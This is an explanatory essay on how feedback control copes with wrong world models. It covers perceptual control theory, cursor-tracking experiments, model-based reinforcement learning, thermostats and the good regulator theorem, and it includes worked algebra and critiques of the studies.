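# When an agent's model of the world is wrong: how well feedback keeps it on target, and how the model is repaired

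## How an agent acts on what it perceives, and how its model can be wrong

In engineering and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. A driver holding a lane, a thermostat and a warehouse robot are all agents. Some agents act only on what they currently sense. Others also have a world model, which predicts how the world will respond to their actions, and use it to choose what to do. No such model is exact. The model error is the difference between what the model predicts and what happens. Sometimes this error hardly matters. For example, a car's cruise control keeps the car near its set speed on a hill that nobody programmed into it. But a robot arm repeating a memorised sequence of movements may knock over a cup that is two centimetres out of place.

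Engineers call it open-loop control when an agent follows a plan without checking the results of its actions, and closed-loop control when it continuously acts on the results it perceives. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, illustrates the difference with a robot crossing a grid. In still air, a fixed list of moves and a rule that assigns a move to every square take the robot along the same path to the goal. When wind pushes the robot upward, the fixed list no longer gets it to the goal, but the rule still does because each move depends on the robot's actual position. Open-loop and closed-loop control would behave identically only with an exact model, perfect knowledge of the robot's state and no outside interference.

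### The control loop and perceptual control theory

The perception in a control loop is the agent's current reading of some variable, such as a car's speed. The reference is the value at which the agent tries to hold that reading. The error is the reference minus the perception. It drives the output (here the throttle), which changes the speed. A disturbance is an influence on the variable from outside the agent, such as a hill or a headwind. Cruise control needs no sensor for hills because a hill shows up as a loss of speed. Tracking means keeping the perception close to the reference, whether or not the reference changes.

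William T. Powers built a theory of behaviour on this loop in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. The theory, now called perceptual control theory (PCT), holds that organisms act in order to control what they perceive. An organism sets its references internally, with higher loops setting the references of lower ones, and it varies its actions as needed to keep its perceptions at those references. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives the example of a sugary meal. The meal disturbs blood glucose, which the body is already controlling, rather than acting as a stimulus that causes a response. Lindsay (1974), who reviewed the book for *Science*, accepted that the model differed in kind from stimulus-response psychology but thought Powers exaggerated how universal that psychology was.

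No part of the loop described so far makes predictions, and PCT holds that most behaviour doesn't need them. Whether a good regulator must still contain a model is an old dispute, and the good regulator theorem addresses it. The algebra shows how well a loop can work without prediction.

### What the loop does when the world differs from the model

The psychologist Richard Marken, in an essay for the quarterly *Closed Loop* (1993), wrote the loop as two equations:

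r = ko(s* − s)

s = kf r + ke d

Here s is the perception, s* its reference, r the output and d the disturbance. The number ko gives the strength of the agent's reaction to an error, kf the effect of the output on the perception, and ke the effect of the disturbance. Marken assumes that all these relations are linear and all the variables share the same units. Both equations hold at once, so the first can go into the second, which gives s = ko kf (s* − s) + ke d. Collecting the terms in s and dividing yields the steady state:

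s = (ko kf s* + ke d) / (1 + ko kf)

The product ko kf is the loop gain, which measures how strongly the loop opposes an error. With no disturbance, the perception falls short of its reference by a fraction 1/(1 + ko kf). The loop also divides the effect of any disturbance by 1 + ko kf.

The table compares the final perceptions for an agent with ko = 100 and a reference of 1, and for an open-loop planner whose model has kf = 1. The planner calculates that an output of 1 will produce a perception of 1, sends that output and does not check the result. The table first gives the perceptions when the model is right, then when the true kf is 0.5. In the last two rows, a disturbance of size 1 also pushes the perception down (d = −1, with ke = 1).

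| True kf | Disturbance | Closed loop | Open-loop planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.96 | −0.50 |

In the top row, where the model is exact and there is no disturbance, the planner reaches the reference precisely, while the loop stays 1 per cent short. In every other row the planner is far off. Halving kf lowers the loop's result by one percentage point and cuts the planner's in half. With kf at 0.5, the disturbance shifts the closed loop's perception by 1/51, or about 0.02, and the planner's by the full 1. The planner would still miss the reference if its calculation included the disturbance in advance, because it would double its output to 2 and the perception would come to rest at 0.

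Engineers can reduce or remove the loop's small remaining error. One way is to make the output also depend on the accumulated past error. This integral term, part of the controllers that Gammelli and colleagues describe, drives the steady error to zero. Another way is to add the planner's output to the loop's. In the example with kf = 0.5 and no disturbance, adding the planner's mistaken output of 1 brings the perception from 0.98 to 0.99. Even a model that is wrong by a factor of two therefore halves the shortfall, provided a loop corrects the planner's mistake.

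Human control loops seem to have enough gain for this algebra to matter. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, had people use a control stick to steady a bar of light on a screen, and estimated a typical minimum loop gain of about 30. At that gain, treating them as perfect controllers gives an error of about 3 per cent.

The output of such a loop can look as if it came from a good model. As ko grows, r approaches (s* − ke d)/kf, the output that a planner with perfect knowledge of kf and d would choose. In the example, the loop's output roughly doubles, from 0.99 to 1.96, when kf halves, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the agent had learned the new kf. Powers calls this general mistake a behavioural illusion. A bird turns its head very precisely to follow a bug, but the precision comes from the geometry of eye and head and is little evidence of any calculation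 in the bird.

Animals pressing a lever for food provide something close to a natural test of the theory. If each pellet requires n presses, then kf is 1/n, and an animal that controls its rate of food should press twice as fast when n doubles. Powers cites the well-known finding that animals do press faster as n rises. Marken adds that this holds only while n is moderate, and that animals press less when n is higher. His version of the equation can produce either result, depending on the values he gives to the reference and the size of the reward, so the lever data support the theory less strongly than they first seem to.

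### Two assumptions behind the algebra

Powers says that his analysis assumes a stable loop, one that settles quickly after a disturbance. Calculating the steady state doesn't show whether the loop ever reaches it. Working through the example one step at a time shows how it can fail to. With kf = 1 and a perception of 0, the error of 1 produces an output of 100, the perception jumps to 100, and the next output is −9,900. Real outputs take time to change, so Powers lets the output move only a fraction K of the way towards its new value at each step. The loop then settles in a single step if K = 1/(1 + ko kf), and at twice that value it swings back and forth for ever.

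This has an awkward consequence for the idea that a loop needs no model. Suppose a designer believes that kf = 1 and sets K to 1/101. If the true kf is 0.5, the loop merely settles more slowly. If the true kf is above about 2, the swings grow without limit. The loop itself contains no prediction, but whoever tuned it needed a rough idea of kf, and an underestimate does more damage than an overestimate. (Delay in the loop and feedback of the wrong sign set limits of their own, which experiments with cursors bring out.)

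The algebra also assumes that the sensor is accurate. A feedback loop controls the world only through the sensor's reading, so an error in the reading puts the real quantity off target. If a speedometer reads 10 per cent high, cruise control set to 100 will hold the car at about 91, and raising the gain will only keep it closer to that wrong speed. Late readings also cause errors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) classifies a sensor reading with the wrong timestamp as a data error, distinct from a correct reading that the agent's memory misinterprets.

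### Agents that learn a model and plan with it

A loop of this kind reduces its current error, but some goals require increasing the error for a while. To leave a maze, for example, an agent may have to walk away from the exit to get round a wall. Reinforcement learning deals with such problems. At each step the agent is in a state (such as its square in the maze), takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing. It tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state.

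A model-free agent improves its policy directly by trial and error. A model-based agent also learns a world model, called a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the field as combining two steps, learning such a model and planning with it. To plan, the agent runs candidate sequences of actions through the model and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Its planning horizon is the number of steps ahead it considers.

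Carrying out a plan to the end without checking the results is open-loop control, and it has the same weakness as the planner in the table. The usual remedy is to replan after every observation. Engineers call one version of this model predictive control: the agent plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, measures the state again and makes a new plan. Suppose a robot stands one metre from its target, and every command moves it half as far as its model predicts. A single command meant to cover the whole metre leaves it 50 centimetres short. If it replans after each command, the gap halves every time, and after seven commands it is within a centimetre of the target, even though its model has not been corrected.

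Planning this often takes computation, so some agents replan less often. The game-playing agent in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) compared each new state with its prediction and kept to its plan unless its own position was not as predicted or a dangerous object within three squares had moved unexpectedly. This saves computation, but the agent then depends on its designers having guessed correctly which surprises matter.

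### Where model error comes from

Some models are wrong from the start. Their form may be too simple for the world, or training may have failed to capture something that was there all along. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark for games with randomness, found an example in DreamerV3 and STORM, two well-known agents with learned world models. The researchers repeated one action for 1,000 steps in two versions of the Atari game BankHeist, one of which added random events that did not depend on the agent's actions. The true variance of the game's states was about 300 higher in that version, but the variance the models predicted hardly differed, so both models greatly underestimated the uncertainty in what would come next.

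A model that was right can also become wrong when the world changes. *STORI* tested this too, and both models became much less accurate after the game's rules changed. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) proposes a repair for abrupt changes. The agent monitors its own prediction error and treats a sudden shift in it as a sign that the world has changed. It then discards the experience it stored before that point but keeps what it has learned about how to represent its observations. There is still little controlled evidence on changing worlds. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates five components of an environment that can change, and reports finding no earlier study that had altered each of them in the same environment while an agent kept learning. The paper then describes running such tests on a grid of 30 by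 30 squares.

In other cases the agent enters states on which it has no data, even though the world has not changed. *Towards Safe World Models* attributes much of this to a mismatch between the policy that collected the training data and the policy that the agent later learns, which may favour actions that the data barely cover. These cases overlap with those in which the world has changed, since a change in lighting or friction can also take an agent outside its data even if it acts as usual.

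An agent may not easily detect that conditions differ from its training data. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for testing world models, reports that planning success fell steeply for most models after even mild visual changes. When the task was to push a T-shaped block, prediction error rose as conditions moved further from the training data, but the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. An alarm based on prediction error may therefore detect an abrupt change in the world but still be a poor guide to whether the next plan will work.

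We can ask of any agent with a faulty model, whether a person moving a cursor or a language model, if it still tracks its reference and how its model gets repaired. Model repair here means changing the world model or the loop's settings in response to errors found during use. An agent can do well at one and badly at the other. The loop with ko = 100 tracks to within 2 per cent when kf halves, but learns nothing about kf. The open-loop planner misses by half, but if it checks afterwards, it can see that an output of 1 produced 0.5, correct its estimate of kf to 0.5, and hit the reference exactly next time with an output of 2.

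Repairing the model can also make things worse. If the disturbance of −1 is present during that check, the planner sees a result of −0.5. If it attributes the whole error to its model, it will set kf to −0.5, send an output of −2, and get a result of −2, which is further from the reference than before. A second trial with an output of 2 would have given 0. From the two results, the planner could have worked out that kf is 0.5 and the disturbance is −1, as long as the disturbance was the same in both trials.

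## A person keeps a cursor on a target while hidden forces move it

In a tracking task, a person moves a handle or a mouse to keep a cursor lined up with a target on a screen. The task is useful for studying control because the computer records every variable outside the person's head, including disturbances that the person cannot see. In *Models and their worlds*, Bourbon and Powers (1993) used it to compare three explanations of behaviour. The first is that current stimuli determine what a person does, the second is that people carry out plans they have worked out from experience, and the third is PCT. They turned each explanation into a small computer model and compared its handle movements with a real person's, thirty times a second.

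Pushing the handle forward moved the cursor up the screen, and pulling it back moved the cursor down. In phase 1 the target rose and fell at a constant speed, taking 2.8 seconds each way. The person practised until the average error over a minute was at most 3 per cent of the total movement. Bourbon and Powers fitted all three models to that minute and did not adjust them again.

In phase 2 the target's speed varied at random. Each rise or fall took 1.4, 2.8 or 5.6 seconds, and the person could not know which would come next. Phase 3 kept the random speeds and added a slowly changing random disturbance to the cursor, which now wandered even if the person held the handle still. The person could not see how much of the cursor's position came from the handle and how much from the disturbance. After the models had generated their predictions, the person did each new phase once, for one minute,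 without practice.

### The three models

The stimulus-response model calculates the handle's position by multiplying the target's position by 0.89 and subtracting 0.8, the straight line that best fit the person's movements in phase 1. It doesn't use the cursor's position. The plan-based model, which Bourbon and Powers call "cognitive", repeats the target movement it learned in phase 1 without using the current position of either the target or the cursor. They favored this model by assuming that its memory was perfect and that its muscles carried out every command exactly.

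The PCT model is a loop of four program steps:

c := h + d

p := c − t

error := p* − p

h := h + k × error × dt

Here c is the cursor's position, h the handle's, t the target's, and d is the disturbance. The perception p is the gap between cursor and target, and p* is its reference. The sign := assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left, and dt is the time between steps, 1/30 of a second. The first step describes the world. The agent's part begins with p, so the agent never receives d separately.

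Only two numbers needed fitting. Bourbon and Powers set p* to the person's average gap in phase 1, about one screen unit below the target on a screen 200 units high. They then tried different values of k, which determines how fast the handle moves for a given error, until the model's cursor came as close as possible to the person's. The best value was 8.64 per second. With a stationary target, no disturbance and an error of 10 units, the handle moves 2.9 units in the first thirtieth of a second, and each later pass removes 29 per cent of the remaining error. Less than a tenth of the error is left after seven passes, or about a quarter of a second.

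The table lists the correlation between each model's handle positions and the person's. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Phase | Conditions | Stimulus-response | Plan-based | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regular target | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.989 |
| 2 | Random target speeds | 0.989 | 0.230 | 0.981 |
| 3 | Random speeds and a hidden disturbance | 0.296 | 0.119 | 0.996 |

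All three models do well in phase 1, where the target repeats a pattern and only the handle moves the cursor. The plan-based model fails in phase 2 because it keeps producing the old pattern when the target moves differently. Its assumption that the cursor moves with the handle is still correct, but it receives no information about where the target is.

The stimulus-response model does use the target's position, so it still works in phase 2. However, its correlation of 0.989 seems to be a mistake. Multiplying the target's position by a positive constant and subtracting another constant doesn't change its correlation with the position of the person's handle, so the figure should be 0.966, the correlation Bourbon and Powers give between target and handle. With that figure, the PCT model did better than the stimulus-response model in phase 2 rather than slightly worse.

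In phase 3 the stimulus-response model fails too, because it moves the handle as if nothing else affected the cursor, so the whole disturbance shows up as error. The PCT model responds to the gap between the cursor and the target, whatever caused it, and the person did much the same. The correlation between the cursor's movements and the disturbance was only 0.101, whereas it would have been perfect if the handle had stayed still.

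People do no better than the plan-based model when they work without looking. In *Stimulus-Response vs. Control*, an online demonstration, the user tracks a target and then tries to repeat the hand movements from memory. On the second attempt, the cursor stays far from the target.

### How much the comparison proves

The PCT model's correlation of 0.996 in phase 3 is less impressive than it looks, because Powers's behavioural illusion applies here too. Anyone who keeps the cursor on the target must hold the handle close to t − d. Judging from the size of the person's errors, a perfect tracker's handle would have correlated with the person's at about 0.99, so a planner that knew the disturbance in advance would have scored almost as well as the PCT model.

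The cursor positions are a harder test of the PCT model because they include the person's mistakes. A cursor that stayed exactly on the target would correlate with the person's cursor at 0.977, 0.966 and 0.940 in the three phases. The model's cursor correlated at 0.989, 0.981 and 0.969. Squaring these correlations shows that the model leaves about half as much of the variation unexplained as perfect tracking does. The model therefore reproduces some of this person's errors, which is better evidence for PCT than the handle correlations.

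All these data come from one person. Bourbon and Powers point out that correlations this high are common in tracking studies, even when a year separates the prediction from the behaviour. Marken's *Nature of Control*, another online demonstration, gives about 0.99 as the typical correlation between a practised user's mouse movements and a PCT model's. One person is enough to refute a claim that nobody can track an unpredictable disturbance, and these wider results make it unlikely that this person was unusual. But a value of k fitted to one person can't show how much k varies between people.

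A more serious objection concerns the choice of rival models. Bourbon and Powers expected behaviourists to complain that few of them still believe in such a simple stimulus-response model, and they invited critics to produce a version that could match the data. They also considered a planner that reassesses its surroundings from moment to moment, or compares its plan with what it perceives and acts to remove the difference. They accepted that such a planner would solve the problem, but said it would then be a control system.

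That reply shows that an agent in a changeable world needs feedback, but not that the agent has no world model. Any controller that combined a model with feedback would count as a control system, whatever its model contributed. For example, one part of the agent could move the handle with the target, assuming that the cursor will follow, while a loop like the one above adds a correction x. The handle is then at t + x and the gap between cursor and target is x + d, so the loop only has to correct for the disturbance. Bourbon and Powers did not test such a hybrid. It could pass all three phases, and it would trail the target less than the pure loop does. It might even track too well to match the person, in which case the experiment could have ruled it out.

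### The limits set by speed, delay and sign

The same four steps show when a loop without a model should get into trouble. It is easiest to treat the handle as moving continuously, at a rate of k times the error. If a disturbance rises and falls f times a second, the loop reduces its effect on the cursor to this fraction:

ω / √(ω² + k²), where ω = 2πf

The disturbance in phase 3 varied at up to about 0.2 hertz, or one cycle every five seconds. At that rate ω is 1.26, and with k = 8.64 the loop lets about 14 per cent of the disturbance through. At one cycle a second, 59 per cent gets through. Slower disturbances have less effect, and a constant one eventually has none because the program's last step is an integral term. When the target moves at constant speed, the loop trails it by 1/k, or about 0.12 seconds.

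A higher k would reduce all these errors if the agent could react at once, but people react with a delay. Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, put the shortest plausible delay between seeing something and correcting a hand movement at about 100 milliseconds. In the idealised loop, the cursor swings ever more widely about the target if the delay exceeds (π/2)/k, which is about 180 milliseconds when k is 8.64.

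The reason is the timing of the corrections. The handle's position is an accumulation of past errors, so it swings a quarter of a cycle after the error does. When ω equals k, the correction is as large as the error, and one cycle takes 0.73 seconds. A delay of 0.18 seconds adds another quarter of a cycle, so the correction arrives half a cycle late. By then the error has changed direction, and the correction adds to it instead of cancelling it.

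Delay also limits how much the handle's effect on the cursor can increase before the loop becomes unstable. If each movement of the handle suddenly moves the cursor twice as far, the loop behaves as if k had doubled to 17.28, and the longest delay at which it remains stable falls to 0.09 seconds, which is shorter than the person's minimum delay. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, increasing the handle's effect by a factor of more than 1.8 would make the loop unstable. Halving the effect leaves the loop stable, but it then lets through 28 per cent of a 0.2 hertz disturbance instead of 14 per cent.

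Bourbon and Powers report that the person and the PCT model both keep tracking accurately when the handle's effect is rescaled, becomes nonlinear, or changes over time at a reasonable speed. They give no figures for these variations. Because their program has no delay beyond its own time step, it would not show the instability just described. If a person kept control after a large increase in the handle's effect, they probably started reacting more gently, which is a form of model repair. Powers's later tracking program (2006) fits a delay to each run, in sixtieths of a second, along with the gain, the reference and a damping term.

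### When the handle starts to work backwards

Reversing the handle's effect disrupts tracking much more than rescaling it. Marken and Powers tested a reversal in "Levels of Intention in Behavior" (1989), which Marken later reprinted in *Mind Readings*. While a person was tracking, the computer reversed the connection between handle and cursor without a jump or any other sign of the change.

In the program, the first step becomes c := d − h. The last step still moves the handle in the direction that used to reduce the error, so every correction now makes the error bigger. In the idealised loop with k = 8.64, the error doubles every 0.08 seconds (ln 2 divided by k), so an error of one screen unit would grow to about 32 units in 0.4 seconds. A reaction delay slows the growth, because each push on the handle responds to an earlier, smaller error. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the error doubles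 every 0.13 seconds and grows about eightfold in 0.4 seconds.

When real people do the task, the cursor also runs away from the target in this way at first. Powers described the result in a 1995 message that introduces a later reprint of Bourbon and Powers's paper. For roughly the first 0.4 seconds, the person and the model both moved the cursor away from the target at an exponentially growing rate. Then the person regained control, while the model's cursor kept moving away. *Levels of Control* (2014), an online version of the experiment, reports that the runaway lasts about half a second and that people usually overshoot briefly in the other direction before settling.

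The runaway is good evidence that a loop with a fixed sign was controlling the hand at that moment. A person who constantly compared the cursor's movement with a prediction might have noticed the mismatch sooner, although checking a prediction also takes time. However, a loop with fixed settings cannot by itself explain the recovery.

Marken and Powers therefore added a second control level, which monitors how well the first is doing. When it detects a runaway, it reverses the direction in which the first level responds to error. The model then recovered as the person did. Powers acknowledged that the old model had failed first and that they used the failure to work out what to change. The match with the person's recovery is therefore weaker evidence than the predictions for phases 2 and 3, which Bourbon and Powers made before they had the data.

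The second level does not need to predict where the cursor will go, but it does depend on an assumption about what has gone wrong. If the delay in the loop became too long, the error would also grow, but it would swing from side to side, and reversing the response would turn those swings into runaway growth. To handle both faults, the second level would have to tell them apart and have a remedy for each. The system's designer or the person's past experience must therefore supply some knowledge of how the world can change.

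Experience seems to matter for people too. *Levels of Control* advises users to learn ordinary tracking first, and warns that they will probably need a while to learn how to regain control after a reversal. So recovery in half a second is a practised skill, and may be a poor guide to how someone who has never used a reversed handle would do. Practised users could be switching between two habits, one for each direction of the handle, or choosing between two small learned models of how the cursor responds. Either would bring the cursor back to the target, and the recovery time doesn't show which they are using.

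### The dispute over prediction

Researchers who think people use internal models have a stronger alternative to the feedback loop than the plan-based model. *If it looks like online control, it is probably model-based control* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2024) simulated a walker trying to intercept a moving target, and gave its model-based agent constant feedback. The target started 3 metres away and moved at 0.6 metres per second, while the walker moved at 1.29 metres per second and could only steer.

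The agent without a model used the constant bearing angle strategy. The bearing angle is the direction of the target measured against a fixed reference direction. If it stays constant as the walker gets closer, the two are on course to meet. The strategy turns the walker to stop the angle from changing, and damps the turning to prevent sudden swerves. It uses only current sensory input.

The model-based agent kept a running estimate of its own position and the target's. At each step it predicted what should happen next and corrected the prediction with the new observation, giving less weight to less reliable observations. Its estimate also allowed for the delay in its senses. It then steered to end close to the target without too much turning.

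With little noise and no delay, the two agents walked almost the same paths, and either one could be adjusted to reproduce the other's average path, so average paths can't show which method a person uses. Straub and Rothkopf then added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds, and noise in perception and movement within the range found in people. They counted a trial as a success if the walker finished within 75 centimetres of the target. The model-based agent succeeded in at least three quarters of trials at every setting. The agent without a model began to fail after only small increases in noise, and did worse with the longer delay.

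Straub and Rothkopf conclude that people probably have some form of internal model, since they intercept targets reliably despite noise and delay, but say that the simulation doesn't prove this. One reason for caution is that they tested a single steering rule with no memory. A rule that averaged its readings over a short period would be less sensitive to noise, though it would add some delay, and it would still make no predictions. Their model-based agent also had an accurate model of the walker, the noise and the delay. The simulation therefore shows how useful a good model can be when sensing is poor, but not what happens to an agent that believes its senses are 100 milliseconds late when they are 200. They suggest measuring how much people's paths vary from trial to trial, since noise and delay made the paths of the agent without a model spread out much more.

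Parker and colleagues reply on behalf of PCT, using data from 28 people who tracked a target with a joystick. Earlier studies found that people follow irregular targets about 180 to 200 milliseconds late but follow a regular sine wave with almost no lag. Many researchers take this as a sign that the brain predicts the target's path. Parker and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, in which people perceive a moving target slightly ahead of where it is, by an amount that depends on its current speed. An ordinary control loop then keeps the cursor on that shifted position.

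This might work because the idealised loop trails a steadily moving target by 1/k seconds, so aiming it at the point the target will reach 1/k seconds later removes the lag. The person doesn't need to remember the target's pattern. The method should work less well when the target changes speed without warning, because the perceived speed is then out of date.

Parker and colleagues fitted a loop with this shift and a loop without it to each person's tracking, at 60 different assumed delays. For sine waves, the shifted loop fitted better once the assumed delay exceeded 120 milliseconds. Since the real delay is probably at least 100 milliseconds, a simple shift could explain how people keep up with a regular target. For irregular targets, the shift gave no advantage until the assumed delay exceeded 300 milliseconds, and Parker and colleagues conclude that people probably don't use it for those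 targets. The targets were slow (each sine wave took about 16 seconds), so the result may not apply to fast movements such as catching a ball.

The lag with irregular targets also fits a loop without prediction. For slow movements, the idealised loop lags by about 1/k even if its sensing is delayed, so a lag of 180 to 200 milliseconds implies a k between 5 and 5.6. At those values the loop remains stable with delays of up to about 0.28 seconds, well above the minimum delay for people. People can do without a model here because they react gently enough to keep the loop stable, but reacting gently also means they always lag a little behind the target.

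Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a model. The shift isn't a world model, because it contains no information about how the cursor responds to the hand, though someone who favours internal models could call it a small model of the target, in which the target keeps its present speed. The more substantial disagreement is over whether people store regularities and use them later. Parker and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which people tracked repeated stretches of an irregular path more accurately than new ones, even when they hadn't noticed the repetition. A shift based on current speed can't explain that improvement, because it would help equally with both. Parker and colleagues accept that this kind of anticipation may require an internal model of the target's pattern, so their case against prediction is strongest for irregular targets that people have never tracked before.

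## The thermostat, and the theorem that a good regulator must be a model

Much of the dispute over internal models depends on what counts as a model, and people disagree even about a household thermostat. A simple thermostat turns the heating on when its sensor reads below one temperature and off when it reads above a slightly higher one. Richard Kennaway, who has written about control systems for general readers, argues that this device contains no model of anything. He uses "model" as designers of model-based controllers do, to mean signals inside the controller that relate to one another in the same way as the corresponding properties of the outside world. The thermostat has only its switching rule, and nothing in it predicts how the room will respond to the heating.

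Some critics reply that any correlation with the surroundings is already a model. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature, so someone who examined the strip could describe the room more briefly than someone who hadn't seen it. Kennaway answers that a thermometer can contain the same strip but control nothing, so the correlation, though real, can't explain the control.

Other critics point to the designer's knowledge. Most devices one could build from a strip and a switch would heat the room at the wrong times, and the ones in shops work because someone who understood rooms chose the rule. Kennaway agrees that the designer had a model, but argues that the designer didn't put it into the thermostat, which works only by what was put into it.

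The two sides are answering different questions. The designer's knowledge explains why the thermostat suits the house, while the switching rule explains how it holds the temperature. The difference matters when the house changes. If the owner installs underfloor heating, the room will overshoot because the floor keeps releasing heat for hours after the boiler stops. The thermostat cannot use its designer's knowledge, so somebody else has to repair the model.

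### A candle under the sensor

One of Kennaway's exercises is to warm a thermostat with a candle. Suppose the flame keeps the sensor 5 degrees warmer than the room, and the dial is set to 20. The heating stays off until the room has cooled to 15 degrees, and the thermostat then holds it there. Like the cruise control with the faulty speedometer, the thermostat keeps its reading on target while the room stays 5 degrees too cold.

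Institutions can make the same mistake. Kennaway mentions a target for waiting times in Britain's National Health Service. Doctors could meet it by refusing bookings more than four weeks ahead, but patients waited as long as before.

A world model would help a little with the candle. A thermostat that predicted how fast the room cools could raise an alarm if the reading didn't drop during an hour without heating on a cold night. But with one sensor, it couldn't distinguish a candle from a log fire that really was warming the room. A second sensor on the far wall could do that without any prediction.

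### Two Atari games without training

Controllers that perform well without learning, a much-cited kind of PCT demonstration, also raise the question of where the knowledge is located. In *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games*, Gulrez and Mansell (2021) built one that played both Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and Pong, a form of table tennis. Its best score in Breakout was 862, compared with 401 for DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning agent that had trained on 10 million frames. Gulrez and Mansell give the human record as 864. In Pong, its best score was 18 out of 21 in a version of the game that skips frames, and it scored 21 every time in a version that doesn't.

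These are best scores. Across 500 games, Gulrez and Mansell report an average of more than 400 in Breakout and winning margins of five or six points in Pong, which is still good for a program that had never played before.

The designers, however, had done much of what the other agents had to learn. They cropped the screen to the playing area and used standard image software to locate the ball and the paddle. They chose to control the distance between the two, with a reference of zero. They also designed a hierarchy of four loops, in which the distance error sets a direction for the paddle, the direction error sets a position, and the position error sets how often to press the button. But they didn't tune the loops, and set every gain to 1.

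The comparison with DQN shows that once someone has picked the right variable, a feedback loop can play these games without predicting where the ball will go. It doesn't show that control beats learning, because DQN started from the screen image and the score and had to learn that the ball mattered. Keeping the paddle under the ball also doesn't steer the ball towards a particular brick, so at the end of Breakout play tended to get stuck with one or two bricks left, and the controller usually lost a life.

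### The good regulator theorem

In the best-known argument on the other side, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anyone who wants to regulate a system well must build a model of it. They describe regulation with three sets of events. At an airport, S would contain the positions and fuel levels of the aircraft, R the actions of the control tower, and Z the outcomes. Each combination of an action and a system event produces exactly one outcome.

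Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), which is 0 if the same outcome always occurs and grows as outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible. They assume that the system's events have fixed probabilities, and they describe a regulator by the probability of each action given each event. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator uses a mapping from the system's events, S, to its own actions, R, with one definite action for each event. The regulator is a model in the sense that its actions are the system's events "as seen through a mapping".

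The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal tower sometimes gives one instruction and sometimes another for the same aircraft position, and the two lead to different outcomes. If these outcomes occur 60 and 40 per cent of the time overall, the entropy is 0.97 bits. The tower could lower it by giving the instruction that leads to the more common outcome a little more often. At 70 and 30 per cent the entropy would be 0.88 bits, so the tower was not optimal. An optimal regulator may therefore vary its action for a given event only if the outcome stays the same. It can then always take the same action, which makes it simpler and no worse.

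This is much less than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby note that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. The mapping also need not contain any information about the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it could assign the same action to every event. Zero entropy means only that the outcome is constant, so a thermostat that always held a room at 5°C would achieve it even if the target were 20°C.

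More importantly for the thermostat, the mapping runs from what the system is doing to what the regulator does, and contains no prediction of what will happen next. Conant and Ashby's example of regulation is a hunter shooting at a pheasant, where prediction seems natural, but nobody can look inside the hunter to check. Kennaway suggests an automatic anti-aircraft gun instead. Some of these guns may contain a model of the target's flight and others may not, and an engineer can open one up to find out.

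Conant and Ashby also argued that regulators that act on errors, as thermostats do, are inferior because some variation must always remain. A cow's brain raises heat production when the blood cools, but this reflex can begin only after the blood has cooled. The cow also responds when its skin senses cold air, which can happen before its blood cools. Responding to the cause is faster, but doing only that leaves mistakes uncorrected, as in any open-loop control.

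If the probabilities of the system's events change, the best mapping changes too. Conant and Ashby conclude that a changing system needs a changing model, but their theorem gives no method for finding the new mapping.

### Reading beliefs into a regulator

A recent reformulation applies to every successful regulator, but with a weaker kind of model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, start with an agent and an environment that each have a set of possible states. They call the agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable combined states that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then attribute to each state of the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany that agent state.

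For example, suppose a room warms by one degree a minute with the heating on and cools at the same rate with it off. A thermostat reads the temperature at the end of each minute, and switches the heating off at 21 degrees and on at 19. Once the room has settled into this cycle, its temperature at the start of each minute is 19 or 20 if the heating is on, and 20 or 21 if it is off. An observer can therefore read "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

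Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs defined in this way always change consistently. If someone who knew how the room behaves held the belief for "on" and then saw a reading of 21, they would conclude that the room was at 21, which fits the belief for "off". The proof covers systems that change in discrete steps without randomness.

The beliefs can be false. If a candle warms the sensor by 2 degrees, the room cycles between 17 and 19 instead. The sensor's readings are the same as before, so an observer who doesn't know about the candle can keep attributing the old beliefs to the thermostat, and every reading will seem to confirm them.

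The beliefs that the theorem attributes to a regulator can also be empty. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop. The theorem applies to it, but a doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs about a case that change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues say the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone designing a regulator must begin by building a model.

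### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

Control engineers have a more demanding result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Under certain assumptions, a controller that completely removes the effect of a disturbance must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

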